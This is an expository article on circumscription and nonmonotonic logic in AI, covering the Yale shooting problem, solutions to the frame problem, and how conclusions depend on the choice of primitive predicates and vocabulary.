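Someone loads the gun, waits and then shoots, which leads in turn to situations S1, S2 and S3. Ordinary logic implies only that Fred is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1. Circumscription was supposed to add that the gun is still loaded in S2 and that Fred is dead in S3.

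We can find a model like this by working forwards. Nothing requires loading to be an exception for "alive", so we assume it is not, and Fred is alive in S1. Nothing requires waiting to be an exception for "alive" or "loaded", so both are still true in S2. The shot then has to be an exception for "alive", and Fred dies.

But we can also work backwards from the assumption that the shot is not an exception for "alive". Then the gun can't be loaded in S2, because shooting a loaded gun is always such an exception. Since the gun was loaded in S1, it must have become unloaded during the wait, so waiting was an exception for "loaded". Everything else can be normal, and Fred survives.

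| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| Exceptions | (alive, shoot, S2) | (loaded, wait, S1) |

Each set of exceptions has one member, and it is not the same one, so neither set contains the other. Neither can be made smaller, because there has to be at least one exception. If the gun stays loaded during the wait, the shot is an exception, and if it does not, the wait is. (Strictly, both models also contain the exception (alive, shoot, S1), because a shot straight after loading would have killed Fred. Nobody fires it, and since both models share the exception, it does not affect the comparison.)

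Both models are therefore minimal, so we can conclude only that Fred is alive until the shot, not whether he survives it. Hanks and McDermott's general definition of a minimal model fixes every predicate except the minimised one, as McCarthy's did in 1980, but this result depends on letting *holds* vary. If *holds* were fixed, even a model in which Fred died while the gun was being loaded would be minimal.

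Hanks and McDermott were surprised that the axioms had two minimal models. In familiar cases, such as Nixon being both a Quaker and a Republican, two defaults have opposite conclusions. Here there is only one default, but it conflicts with itself, because assuming that it applies at one time creates an exception at another. Splitting Ab by fluent and giving exceptions for "loaded" priority over exceptions for "alive" would produce the expected answer, but that would be the only reason for choosing this priority. The problem is not peculiar to circumscription, since Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in a nonmonotonic logic of McDermott's.

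The two models differ in when the exception occurs. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models whose exceptions come as late as possible, a criterion he called chronological minimality. This criterion selects the intended model. Hanks and McDermott accepted it for their simple notion of persistence, though they noted that if several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded.

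Preferring late exceptions gives the wrong answer when one reasons from effects to causes. Baker and Ginsberg gave an example in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989) that they called the murder mystery, similar to one by Henry Kautz. Fred is alive at first, someone fires a gun at him and then waits, and afterwards Fred is dead. We are not told whether the gun was loaded. The natural conclusion is that it was and that the shot killed him. But chronological minimality selects the explanation in which Fred survives the shot and dies during the wait, because this puts the exception as late as possible.

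Lifschitz had just proposed a version of circumscription that minimises a predicate one point at a time, in an order the user specifies, which can put earlier times first. Hanks and McDermott also objected, more generally, that the user must then find a special axiom for each problem to justify conclusions that already seem right on other grounds. They wrote that the "real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion."

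### Baker's repair: letting the result of an action vary

Andrew Baker kept the usual ordering of models, which prefers those with a smaller set of exceptions, but changed what is fixed and what varies. According to a review of his paper *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus* (1992), he fixes the relation specifying which fluents hold in which situations, and varies the functions whose values are situations, most importantly result.

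| Role | McCarthy's policy | Baker's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimised | Ab | Ab |
| Fixed | result | holds |
| Varying | holds | result |

Under this policy, the set of situations is fixed, and so are the fluents that are true in each one. The models that circumscription compares differ in which situation each action leads to. Prediction is possible because the fluents that are true after an action depend on which situation it leads to.

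To see how this solves the problem, suppose there are four situations, one for each combination of Fred alive or dead and the gun loaded or unloaded. Suppose also that inertia protects false fluents as well as true ones, as in Baker and Ginsberg's version, so that Fred doesn't come back to life without a cause. Firing the gun in the situation where Fred is alive and the gun is loaded must lead to one where he is dead. Every model that circumscription compares therefore contains an exception to inertia for "alive" in that situation, whatever happens in the story.

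Waiting in the alive-and-loaded situation can lead back to the same situation, which needs no exception, or to the alive-and-unloaded one, which needs an exception for "loaded". Under McCarthy's policy, this exception removed the one for shooting, because the gun was no longer loaded in S2. Under Baker's policy, the alive-and-loaded situation still exists, so the exception for shooting in it remains. The model in which the gun becomes unloaded has all the intended model's exceptions and one more, so it is not minimal. Loading therefore leads to the alive-and-loaded situation, waiting leaves Fred and the gun in it, and the shot kills him.

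This argument fails if the necessary situations do not exist. Suppose there are only two, one with Fred alive and the gun unloaded and one with Fred dead and the gun loaded. Loading must lead to a situation where the gun is loaded, and Fred is dead in the only such situation, so in this model loading the gun kills him. Minimisation cannot rule the model out, because it only compares models that have the same situations with the same fluents true in them, and so never compares this one with a model that also has a situation where Fred is alive and the gun is loaded.

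Baker therefore needs an axiom that every consistent combination of fluents occurs in some situation. For two unconnected fluents, this means listing four combinations. In general, the axiom has to define which combinations are consistent. According to the review, Baker does this with a further circumscription, which results in a third-order formula.

Letting result vary also conflicts with the usual assumption in this field that different names stand for different things. Waiting can lead from a situation back to itself only if "S1" and "the result of waiting in S1" can name the same situation. Baker and Ginsberg keep the assumption by distinguishing situations from states. A situation is a sequence of actions, and a state is a list of fluent values, such as [alive, loaded]. They attach the exceptions to states, minimise the exceptions, and let all other predicates vary. They also need an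 axiom that each state has a corresponding situation.

The shooting problem is solved correctly for the same reason as before. Some situation has the state [alive, loaded], so shooting in this state is an exception whether or not Fred is ever in it. Unloading the gun during the wait would add another exception. The murder mystery is also solved correctly. If the gun was loaded, the axioms already require the fatal shot to be an exception, whereas dying during the wait would be a new one.

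Baker and Ginsberg's idea is that whether an action has an unusual effect should not depend on how the situation arose. This seems right for a simple gun but not for one that jams on every third shot. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, point out that the next state can always be made to depend only on the present one if the state includes the history. For the gun that jams, a fluent that counts the shots would be enough. Baker and Ginsberg's repair therefore requires the fluents to include everything about the past that matters.

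In Baker and Ginsberg's blocks world, some states are impossible because two blocks cannot be in the same place. An axiom that every state occurs would therefore contradict the other axioms, so Baker and Ginsberg require only states that are not inconsistent to occur. They minimise inconsistency first, then the conditions that stop an action from succeeding, and then changes. Without this order, one could avoid every change by assuming that every action fails.

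### Lifschitz's repair: minimising causes

Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action*, added axioms about the causal connections between actions and changes, and found that simple forms of circumscription were then enough. He tested this on the shooting problem and on a world of blocks that can be moved and painted. In outline, the axioms state that shooting causes "alive" to become false and that loading causes "loaded" to become true. Circumscription minimises the predicate *causes*, and a fluent changes only if an action causes it to change.

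For the gun to become unloaded during the wait, waiting would have to cause "loaded" to become false. This would enlarge the predicate "causes" without removing anything from it, because shooting causes death by axiom, whether or not the gun is loaded in S2. The model in which Fred survives is therefore not minimal. In the murder mystery, Fred's death can be explained without adding a new cause only if the gun was loaded.

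Both repairs stop the events in a story from affecting which exceptions or causes there are. Under McCarthy's policy, a different course of events could remove an exception that would otherwise have been necessary. Shanahan's *A Circumscriptive Calculus of Events* combines the two techniques and proves that predicting events does not interfere with minimisation in its formalism, even when actions are simultaneous or have indirect or uncertain effects.

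Baker and Ginsberg objected to the causal approach because nobody can list every causal connection. Some effects follow only indirectly, from constraints on what can be true together. *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (Winslett, 1988) describes the ramification problem, which is the problem of determining which facts must change when an action happens.

Suppose we add a fluent "dead", which is true exactly when "alive" is false. We want to conclude that shooting causes Fred to be dead as well as not alive. But in another minimal model, loading the gun kills him. Loading then has two extra effects, making "alive" false and "dead" true, but shooting no longer has to cause "dead", because Fred is never alive when someone fires the loaded gun. Neither model's set of causes contains the other's, so minimisation rules out neither model. In 1989, Baker and Ginsberg considered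 none of the proposed remedies completely satisfactory.

Adding "dead" as a second name for "not alive" is enough to bring back the kind of trade-off that the causal approach was meant to remove. This fluent is harmless in Baker and Ginsberg's own method, since "dead" changes exactly when "alive" does. But other fluents defined in terms of existing ones can cause problems in that method too.

### Why only some fluents should persist

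Suppose a ("lamp A is on") is true, b ("lamp B is on") is false, and somebody switches off lamp A, making a false. Either b stays false and only a changes, or b becomes true and both change. Since {a} is a proper subset of {a, b}, minimal change implies that lamp B stays off.

Now we introduce the fluent f, defined as "a or b", which for the lamps means "the room is lit". It was true at the start because lamp A was on. If the law of inertia applies to f as well, the comparison is different:

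| Outcome | a | b | f | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | true | false | true | |
| Lamp B stays off | false | false | false | {a, f} |
| Lamp B comes on | false | true | true | {a, b} |

Neither set contains the other, so both outcomes are minimal and it no longer follows that lamp B stays off. Under circumscription, lamp B could come on by itself and keep the room lit. The new fluent adds no information about the lamps, since its definition fixes its value in every state. It changes the conclusion only because it, too, is supposed to persist.

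Neither repair helps. Under Baker's policy, switching off lamp A can lead to both lamps being off or to only lamp B being on, and the exceptions are the same as the changes in the table. If we minimise causes, the action must cause either f to become false or b to become true, and again neither set of causes is smaller.

Minimising change would be useless if every combination of a and b formed with "and", "or" and "not" had to persist. For each outcome that differs from the starting state, some combination is true only in that outcome and the starting state. That combination stays the same if that outcome occurs and changes if any other such outcome does. So none of these outcomes' changes would include all of another's, and once an action had to change something, inertia could not help predict what else changed.

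The law of inertia therefore has to be limited to certain fluents, which Lifschitz called frame fluents in 1990. If a and b are frame fluents and f is not, the changes to be minimised are {a} in one outcome and {a, b} in the other, so lamp B stays off. The definition of f then implies that the room goes dark, which is not an exception to inertia because f was not required to persist.

White, in *The Frame Problem and the Semantics of Classical Proofs*, sets out the procedure as Lifschitz gives it. One first selects suitable fluents and states which combinations of the frame fluents' values are possible. Then one lists the postconditions of each action, which are the fluents it makes true, and adds a law of inertia. In White's simplified notation with numbered times, it is

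¬noninertial(f, t) → (f(t) ↔ f(t+1))

Finally, one minimises noninertial while keeping the postconditions fixed. Lifschitz stresses that fluents are terms, so they name things and, unlike formulas, cannot be joined with "or". The language may contain the formula "a is true or b is true", but this does not create a third fluent unless somebody introduces a name for it. White warns that closing the fluents under disjunction is likely to make the method fail.

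Shanahan allows names for such combinations, which he calls compound fluents. Rules define when a compound fluent is true in terms of its parts but, as White notes, it plays no role in the minimisation. One can therefore ask whether the room is lit after switching off lamp A without assuming that the room tends to stay lit. Baker and Ginsberg similarly describe a state by "alive" and "loaded" and derive "dead" from these.

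Action languages, which formally describe the effects of actions, also came to separate inertial fluents from the others. Prokopenko and Peppas ask when this division helps in languages where a change in one fluent can cause a change in another, and how it affects solutions to the ramification problem.

Other formalisms suspend inertia for particular fluents at particular times. *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* does this with a predicate called Occlude. For a coin toss, for example, the axioms can exempt "heads is up" from inertia during the toss, so that either result is possible, and let it persist again once the coin has landed. Kartha and Lifschitz use a predicate called release, which has the same function for simple actions with uncertain results. The circumscription policy hardly changes, because the exemptions are in the axioms.

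None of these methods determines which fluents should be the frame fluents. With two lamps, the choice looks obvious only because we already know, from outside the logic, that each lamp has its own switch and that the light in the room depends on both. The choice can greatly affect the prediction. White cites his own result that, in propositional logic, suitable primitives can produce any outcome consistent with the axioms and the postconditions.

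Even a sensible frame fluent may not persist when other people are acting. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* remarks that, while somebody is looking up a phone number, their possessions are not guaranteed to stay where they are.

### In what sense the problem is solved

Some solutions to the frame problem do not use circumscription. If entering is the only action that affects who is in a room, we can add two axioms: anybody who was outside and is now inside must have entered, and nobody who was inside is now outside. These are called explanation closure axioms, and *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* credits the approach to Andrew Haas. They list the possible explanations for each kind of change instead of minimising changes. A program can often generate them from the axioms about effects, but Lifschitz notes that extending them to actions with indirect effects is not straightforward.

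Lifschitz gives most of the credit to a default that Reiter proposed in 1980, before the Yale shooting problem. It lets one conclude that a fluent true before an action is still true afterwards, provided that this is consistent to assume. In the 1980s people came to doubt this default along with the others. Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had not tested it, because their default logic version used a default that minimised Ab instead.

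Reiter's default does not solve the shooting problem if the effect of shooting is written as an ordinary implication. "If the gun is loaded, Fred is dead after the shot" is then equivalent to "if Fred is alive after the shot, the gun was not loaded". One can use inertia to keep Fred alive and infer that the gun was unloaded, which blocks the default that it stays loaded. The solution is to write the effect as a one-way rule, as Hudson Turner did for actions in 1997. In a program with such a rule, one can infer Fred's death from the gun being loaded, but cannot infer from his survival that the gun was unloaded. Since no other rule implies that the gun became unloaded, it stays loaded and Fred dies.

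By 2001, programmers were using the default that values persist in a practical answer set programming system, the RCS Advisor, which checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre if several parts of its Reaction Control System had failed. One of its rules says that a wire keeps its value from one moment to the next unless the program can conclude otherwise. Flipping a switch directly changes only the state of the switch, and the program works out the other effects from rules about how the device is connected. The programmers still had to decide that the values of wires should persist.

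The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", meaning that several solutions are now good enough for logic-based AI research. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues likewise present standard frameworks as solving the classical problems of representing actions. Given a list of fluents that should persist and a description of what actions do, these methods can predict what stays the same without a separate axiom for every action and fluent. They don't explain why the list should include "loaded" but not Fodor's "fridgeon", a property that every particle has while his fridge is on.

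## The same facts stated with different primitive predicates

In the example of the two lamps, adding the fluent "the room is lit" changed a prediction because the law of inertia then applied to one more fluent. Conclusions can also change when the number of predicates and their roles stay the same and only the vocabulary differs. The primitive predicates of a vocabulary are the ones its user takes as basic and uses to define the others. Recoding means replacing one set of primitives with another that can express exactly the same facts.

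### Two lamps and four vocabularies

Suppose the only axiom is that at least one of two lamps is on. Let a stand for "lamp A is on" and b for "lamp B is on". These are atoms, the primitives of propositional logic, and each is either true or false. Minimising an atom means preferring models in which it is false. If we minimise every atom, one model is preferred to another when its true atoms are a proper subset of the other's.

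With a and b as primitives, the models {a} and {b} are minimal and {a, b} is not, so exactly one lamp is on. This is the same exclusive "or" as in the example with two blocks.

We now replace b with c, "the lamps match", which is true when both are on or both are off. This loses no information, because lamp B is on exactly when a and c are both true or both false. The axiom becomes "if the lamps match, lamp A is on", which allows the same three arrangements as before. But both primitives are false in the model where only lamp B is on, so that model is strictly below the other two, and it follows from circumscription that only lamp B is on. The table lists the true primitives in each model for this vocabulary and three others.

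| Primitives, all minimised | Both lamps on | Only A on | Only B on | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a, b | a | b | exactly one lamp is on |
| a, c | a, c | a | none | only B is on |
| b, c | b, c | none | b | only A is on |
| not-a, not-b | none | not-b | not-a | both are on |

The last row uses "off" as the primitive predicate. Minimising it leaves as few lamps off as possible, so both are on.

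The result depends on which arrangement makes every primitive false. If the axioms allow that arrangement, it is strictly below all the others, so it is the only minimal model. In the first row, that arrangement has both lamps off. The axiom excludes it, which leaves two minimal models.

Any two primitives chosen from a, b, c and their negations describe both lamps completely, unless one is the negation of the other. This gives twelve possible vocabularies. Nine of them determine the state of both lamps, with each of the three permitted arrangements being the answer in three vocabularies. The other three vocabularies each leave two models. One of these vocabularies is a and b. Another is a and not-c ("the lamps differ"), which implies that lamp B is on but leaves the state of lamp A undetermined.

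### Making any model the only minimal one

The same method works for every propositional theory. Given any model m of the theory, we keep the atoms that are false in m and replace each atom p that is true in m with "not p′" in the axioms, where p′ is a new atom that is true exactly when p is false. The new axioms allow the same possibilities as the old ones, and we can recover every old atom from the new vocabulary.

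In the new vocabulary, m makes every atom false. It is still a model, because rewriting the axioms did not change what they allow. Every other model makes at least one atom true, so m is strictly below all of them. Circumscription therefore implies everything that is true in m.

A suitable vocabulary can therefore yield any conclusion consistent with the axioms, because such a conclusion is true in some model, and one can choose that model as m. If the axioms leave a question open, one vocabulary yields the answer "yes" and another "no". No vocabulary can yield a conclusion that contradicts the axioms, because a minimal model is still a model. The only conclusions that follow in every vocabulary are those that already follow from the axioms in ordinary logic.

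In the Tweety example, replacing one predicate by its negation can change the conclusion. If we replace Ab by Normal, the default becomes "every normal bird flies", which sounds at least as natural as "every bird that is not Ab flies". When Tweety is the only object, the axioms have a model in which it is not a penguin, does not fly and is not normal. Minimising Penguin, Flies and Normal leaves only this model. If we also replace Penguin by NonPenguin and minimise that instead, it follows that Tweety is a penguin.

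A ban on negative predicates would not stop the conclusions from depending on the choice of primitives. Minimising Normal is the same as maximising Ab, but not every change of primitives swaps a predicate for its negation. For example, "the lamps match" is not the negation of either lamp's being on. A ban would also need a test for which predicates are negative, and wording is not a reliable one, since "off" is as ordinary a word as "on" and Ab is itself the negation of "normal".

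Predicates that apply to several objects need a slightly different recoding. In the earlier example, at least one of b1 and b2 is a block, and minimising Block left open which one. Now introduce a predicate Odd, which is true of b1 if b1 is not a block and true of b2 if b2 is a block. If b1 is the only block, nothing is Odd. If b2 is the only block, both are Odd, and if both are blocks, only b2 is Odd. Minimising Odd instead of Block therefore implies that b1 is the only block. The same construction can select any chosen model of the axioms if the domain is finite, every object has a name, and the axioms state that the named objects are distinct and are the only objects. The new predicate is defined to be true of exactly those objects for which the original predicate's truth value differs from its value in the chosen model.

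### Choosing which history counts as unchanged

The same freedom exists in propositional theories of action, according to a result White cites from his earlier paper *Intensionality and Circumscription* (2002). The new fluents must be defined differently at different times. Negating atoms is not enough, because these theories minimise changes and a fluent changes exactly when its negation does.

The Yale shooting problem can illustrate this. *Causality, Modality, and Explanation* (White 2008) uses a version in which the gun is loaded at time 0, someone waits and then shoots, and the shot also empties the gun. In the intended history, "alive" and "loaded" both become false at time 2. In the unintended one, the gun is already unloaded at time 1 and the victim survives. Counting changes would favour the unintended history, which has one change where the intended one has two. Comparing sets of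 changes rules out neither history, as in the original version.

We can replace "loaded" with a fluent k. At time 0, k is true if the gun is loaded, and at every later time it is true if the gun is not loaded. Anyone who knows the time can translate between the two. In the unintended history, k and "alive" are true throughout, so nothing changes. In the intended history, k becomes false at time 1 and true again at time 2, when the victim also dies. Minimising change in this vocabulary therefore implies that the victim survives.

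In the same way, one can redescribe any history that the axioms and postconditions allow, including the intended one, so that it contains no change. For each old fluent, one defines a new fluent that is true at a time exactly when the old one has the value it has at that time in the chosen history. All the new fluents are then true throughout that history. If the initial situation is known, every other history contains at least one change, so the chosen history is the only minimal one. White identifies the remaining problem of choosing fluents with Goodman's "grue" paradox.

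In 2008 White made the broader claim that a suitable choice of primitives can produce any ordering of the models. This is true for any finite set of models if one may add redundant primitives. For each model s, one adds an atom that is true in s and in every model meant to rank above s. The atoms true in one model are then a subset of those true in another exactly when the first is meant to rank at or below the second. The claim isn't literally true of vocabularies with only two atoms, since none of the twelve such vocabularies for the lamps leaves all three models minimal.

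Redundant primitives can also make circumscription useless. Suppose we describe the lamps by four atoms, "both are on", "only A is on", "only B is on" and "neither is on", and minimise all four. Exactly one of these is true in each arrangement, so no model is below another, and circumscription adds nothing to the axiom that at least one lamp is on.

### Equivalent theories and translated theories

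Replacing a theory with a logically equivalent one does not change the result of circumscription, provided the policy stays the same. Amir notes this property, which is called left logical equivalence. For example, "at least one lamp is on" and "if lamp A is off, lamp B is on" have the same models. They therefore have the same minimal models, because minimality is defined only in terms of models and the extensions of predicates in them. In logic programs, equivalent wordings can give different results, as the two versions of the rule about flying birds showed.

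A translation into another language defines each old primitive in the new language and pairs every old model with a new one in which the same facts hold. In ordinary logic, if a conclusion follows from some axioms, its translation follows from the translated axioms. This does not always hold for circumscription if the policy in each language is to minimise all the primitives, because "all the primitives" refers to different properties in the two languages.

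One can see this by putting a, b and c into a single language, with an axiom that c is true exactly when a and b have the same value. Given this axiom, "a or b" and "if c, then a" are equivalent, so they give the same conclusions under the same policy. Minimising a and b while c varies implies that exactly one lamp is on, but minimising a and c while b varies implies that only lamp B is on. The apparent difference between two languages is therefore a difference between two policies in the same language.

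Recoding can also matter when the minimised atom stays the same. Suppose we always minimise a, and consider three ways to treat the other atom:

- If b is fixed, the models with only A on and with only B on are both minimal, so exactly one lamp is on.
- If c is fixed instead, the model with only B on is below the one with only A on, because the lamps differ in both. The model with both lamps on has no competitor. It follows that lamp B is on, but not whether lamp A is.
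- If the other atom varies, it makes no difference whether it is b or c. In either case, only lamp B is on.

Varying atoms do not affect how models compare, so one can exchange them freely as long as the language can still express the same facts. One can also recode fixed atoms in terms of one another, because models that agree on the old atoms also agree on the new ones. Replacing b with c is different because c is defined using a, which is being minimised. When c is fixed, one lamp can change only if the other does too.

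A conclusion can depend on a minimised predicate that it does not mention. William Craig proved that if one sentence follows from another in ordinary logic, some intermediate sentence follows from the first, implies the second, and uses only symbols that they share. Amir proves counterparts for circumscription in which the intermediate sentences may also need the minimised predicates. His example is a theory with the single axiom "if not a, then b". If a is minimised and b varies, b follows. But the only sentences about b alone that follow from the axiom in ordinary logic are tautologies such as "b or not b", and circumscribing these does not yield b. If a means "lamp A is on" and b means "lamp B is on", the conclusion that lamp B is on therefore depends on the decision to minimise "lamp A is on".

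### Translating the policy

If we translate the policy along with the theory, the conclusions stay the same. In the language of a and c, "lamp B is on" is the formula "a ↔ c". To translate the policy of minimising a and b, we minimise a and this formula, and let c vary. These formulas have the same truth values as a and b had in the corresponding models, so it again follows that exactly one lamp is on.

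McCarthy's formula circumscription provides for such policies. For a formula E, McCarthy's definition, put into the same notation as Amir's formula for minimising a predicate, amounts to

A(Z) ∧ ∀z (A(z) → ¬(E(z) < E(Z)))

Here Z stands for all the predicates that may change, A for the axioms, and E(Z) for the set of things that satisfy E when those predicates have the extensions Z. The formula works like the one for minimising a predicate, except that no alternative z may make the extension of E, rather than that of a predicate, strictly smaller. When a policy minimises several formulas, one compares the extensions of all of them.

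Translation preserves the conclusions if the new policy minimises the formulas that define the old minimised predicates and fixes those that define the old fixed ones. In paired models, each old predicate has the same extension as its defining formula in the new language. One old model is therefore below another exactly when the same is true of the corresponding new models. The minimal models then correspond, and so do the conclusions drawn from them.

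The conclusions therefore depend on which properties a policy minimises or fixes, however they are expressed. Somebody who knows only the vocabulary of a and c can write the policy "minimise a and a ↔ c", but the axioms give them no reason to prefer it to "minimise a and c". The translation preserves a choice that somebody made in the other vocabulary.

### Whether the dependence is a defect

Logicians discuss this dependence as a failure of uniform substitution. In ordinary propositional logic, a valid inference remains valid when we replace an atom with any formula throughout the premises and conclusion. Under circumscription with all atoms minimised, "a or b" implies "not both a and b". If we replace b with a, the premise becomes "a or a" and the conclusion becomes "not both a and a", so uniform substitution would require us to infer "not a" from "a".

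White gives a practical and a theoretical reason for concern about the failure. In practice, some "magical set of primitives" may produce the right predictions, but the theory gives no guidance on how to find it. The theoretical objection is that what logic and mathematics describe should not depend on the language used to describe it. He compares a vocabulary to a coordinate frame, as McCarthy did in 1980. In his 2012 paper, White writes that "a great deal is being smuggled in" with the choice of primitives.

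White suspects that the same problem affects the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, on which "if the match had been struck, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the closest possible worlds to ours where it is struck. Lewis takes the closeness of worlds as given and does not say how to calculate it from measurements, so the question of vocabulary does not arise explicitly. White argues that calculating closeness from physical measurements might conflict with physics, whose laws do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

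White presents the logician David Makinson as taking the opposite view, citing his *Ways of Doing Logic* (2003) for the position that the failure of uniform substitution has long been familiar and is not a significant problem. The paper's subject is wider than circumscription. Makinson's website describes it as a reflection on what was new in 1985 about AGM, the theory of how to revise beliefs that he developed with Carlos Alchourrón and Peter Gärdenfors.

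There is a good case for treating the failure as normal, since nobody expects a default about birds to remain acceptable if "bird" is replaced by "stone". The failure comes from going beyond classical inference, not from nonmonotonicity. Makinson notes that some monotonic logics also go beyond classical inference, and impossibility theorems show that any logic that does so must restrict substitution or become trivial.

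This defence is convincing for the substitution of a for b, which erases the distinction between two lamps, but less so for recoding, which erases nothing. Translating the policy answers White's theoretical objection, since the conclusions no longer depend on the language. His practical objection remains, because the user still needs a reason to minimise one set of properties rather than another.

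How serious that is depends on what the user wants from circumscription. McCarthy listed seven uses for nonmonotonic reasoning, one of which is as a convention of communication. If a customer orders a bird cage and it arrives without a top, they need not pay, even if they never said that the bird could fly. A customer whose bird is a penguin should have said so. McCarthy remarked that this convention does not require most birds to fly. If most of the birds people ordered cages for could not fly, the convention would be inefficient but not incorrect. For this use, the parties only need to agree on which facts can be left unstated, and they can choose a vocabulary by agreement, as they would a code.

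McCarthy also lists the use of circumscription as a rule of conjecture, for example to conjecture that a tool which is present will work. In this use, the choice of predicates can lead to false beliefs. If someone infers from "at least one lamp is on" that lamp A is off, agreeing to describe the lamps by a and c does not make that conclusion any more likely to be true.

White prefers Norman McCain and Hudson Turner's approach, which requires every fact to have an explanation rather than minimising change. White argues that a good notion of explanation should not depend on language, because a translated explanation is surely still an explanation. In McCain and Turner's system, an action explains its effects, and a fluent that keeps its value from one moment to the next needs no further explanation. A history is acceptable only if the explanations that apply in it determine every fact. In the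 Yale shooting problem, nothing explains why the gun became unloaded during the wait, so the unintended history is not acceptable.

We can test this on the lamps from the frame problem, where lamp A is on, lamp B is off, and somebody switches off lamp A. If only the states of the two lamps persist by default, nothing could explain lamp B coming on, so it stays off. Suppose "the room is lit", meaning that at least one lamp is on, also persists by default. In the history where lamp B comes on, the switch explains why lamp A is off and persistence explains why the room is still lit, which together imply that lamp B is on. That history is now fully explained too, so the system no longer predicts that lamp B stays off.

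White acknowledged in 2012 that the choice of fluents can change the outcome in this system too. He still considered it an improvement on circumscription, because different choices can also give the same notion of explanation. The system's rules can be translated into any equivalent language without changing the predictions, but whoever writes them must first decide whether a lit room needs an explanation for staying lit.

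## How much of the dependence can be removed

McCain and Turner's system, like circumscription, depends on what its users treat as basic. Some other method of drawing conclusions that the premises don't guarantee might avoid this. Whether such a method exists depends on which changes of language must leave its conclusions unchanged, and on whether the reasoner starts only from facts or also from default rules.

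### The substitution argument

The most demanding condition is closure under uniform substitution, which requires inferences to remain valid when their atoms are uniformly replaced with any formulas. Circumscription fails this condition. Muravitsky (2022), in *Two Modes of Nonmonotonic Consequence*, calls the condition structurality and traces it to a 1958 paper by Łoś and Suszko.

No useful method of inferring conclusions that the premises do not entail is closed under substitution. Suppose a method infers x from A although A does not entail x. Then some assignment of truth values makes A true and x false. If we replace each atom that is true under this assignment with a tautology, such as "p or not p", and each atom that is false with a contradiction, such as "p and not p", A becomes a tautology and x becomes a contradiction. If the method were closed under substitution, it would therefore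 have to infer a contradiction from a tautology.

For example, circumscription infers from "at least one of the two lamps is on" that they are not both on. If both lamps are on, the premise is true and the conclusion is false, so we replace both atoms ("the first lamp is on" and "the second lamp is on") with tautologies. The premise then becomes a tautology and the conclusion a contradiction.

The argument assumes only that the method is closed under substitution and never infers a contradiction from a tautology. Any method with both properties infers only classical consequences, whether or not it is monotonic.

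Makinson proved a theorem of this kind in his 2005 textbook *Bridges from Classical to Nonmonotonic Logic*. *A note on Bridges from Classical to Nonmonotonic Logic* (Hosni, 2005) reports his result that, apart from two limiting cases, no closure relation that includes classical logic is closed under substitution. A closure relation is a monotonic consequence relation in which every premise follows from itself and whatever follows from the conclusions already follows from the premises. If a closure relation includes classical logic and a contradiction follows from a tautology in it, everything follows from everything. The limiting cases must therefore be classical logic itself and this trivial relation.

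Makinson uses closure relations as bridges from classical to nonmonotonic logic. These relations are not closed under substitution, and in the most interesting cases neither are the nonmonotonic relations built on them. According to Hosni, Makinson calls the demand for closure under substitution "a habit to suspend".

The failure also occurs in methods that minimise nothing. Muravitsky discusses a relation, based on an idea of Makinson's, in which x follows from A if every way of making A true can be extended to the remaining atoms of x so that x is true too. This relation is symmetric between predicates and between truth values. "Lamp B is on" and "lamp B is off" each follow separately from "lamp A is on". But if we replace "lamp B is on" with a contradiction, the first inference fails.

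### When facts are the only input

Recoding, unlike substitution, loses no information, so it seems fairer to require only that conclusions still hold after recoding. For a method that starts from facts alone, this weaker requirement is just as restrictive.

Suppose a method discards some models of its axioms and infers whatever is true in all the rest, and that equivalent axioms give the same result. The axiom is again "a or b", which allows lamp A to be on alone, lamp B to be on alone, or both to be on. The lamps can also be described by a and d, where d means "the lamps differ". The axiom then becomes "a or d", which has the same form, but the meaning of "first atom true, second atom false" changes from "only lamp A is on" to "both lamps are on".

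A language-independent method has to treat the two formulas alike, because they differ only in the names of their atoms. It also has to reach the same conclusions about the lamps in both vocabularies. So if it discards the arrangement with only lamp A on, it must also discard the one with both on. Other recodings swap other pairs of permitted arrangements and also leave the axiom unchanged, so the method must either keep all three arrangements, as classical logic does, or discard all three and infer a contradiction.

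The same reasoning applies to any finite number of atoms. A consistent method that goes beyond classical logic must depend on the vocabulary if its only input is a set of facts. Avoiding this dependence requires either giving the method something besides facts or limiting the recodings under which its conclusions must stay the same.

### Probabilities and the division into states

A reasoner who uses probabilities can assign a statement a degree of belief without accepting or rejecting it. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, investigate how far this reduces the dependence. They consider constraints such as "a bird flies with probability at least 0.9", which many probability distributions satisfy. An inference procedure selects a set of these distributions and infers whatever holds in all of them, much as circumscription does with models. Selecting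 every distribution that satisfies the constraints gives entailment, which is safe but weak. For example, the constraint about birds entails nothing of interest about red birds.

The best-known procedure that selects fewer is maximum entropy, which chooses the most even distribution the constraints allow. Suppose we know nothing about an object and want the probability that it is colourful. If "colourful" is the only atom, there are two states, and each has probability 1/2. If the atoms are "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means that at least one of them applies, there are eight equally probable states. The object is colourful in seven of them, so the probability is 7/8.

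Counting possible worlds gives the same numbers. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) proposed the random-worlds method, which treats all worlds as equally likely at the start. The degree of belief in a statement is the fraction of worlds compatible with the knowledge base in which it is true, in the limit as the number of individuals grows. They justify equal likelihood by assuming that the knowledge base contains everything the agent knows, so nothing favours one world over another. But the vocabulary determines what counts as one world, and the three colour words divide the colourful case into seven possibilities while leaving the colourless case as one.

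In a second example from Halpern and Koller, half of all birds fly. If the atoms are "bird" and "fly", the four states can be equally likely, and the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. If the atoms are "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three states, because a flying bird must be a bird. These can also be equally likely, which raises the probability of a bird to 2/3. Both vocabularies can express that half of all birds fly, and the example gives no information about how common birds are.

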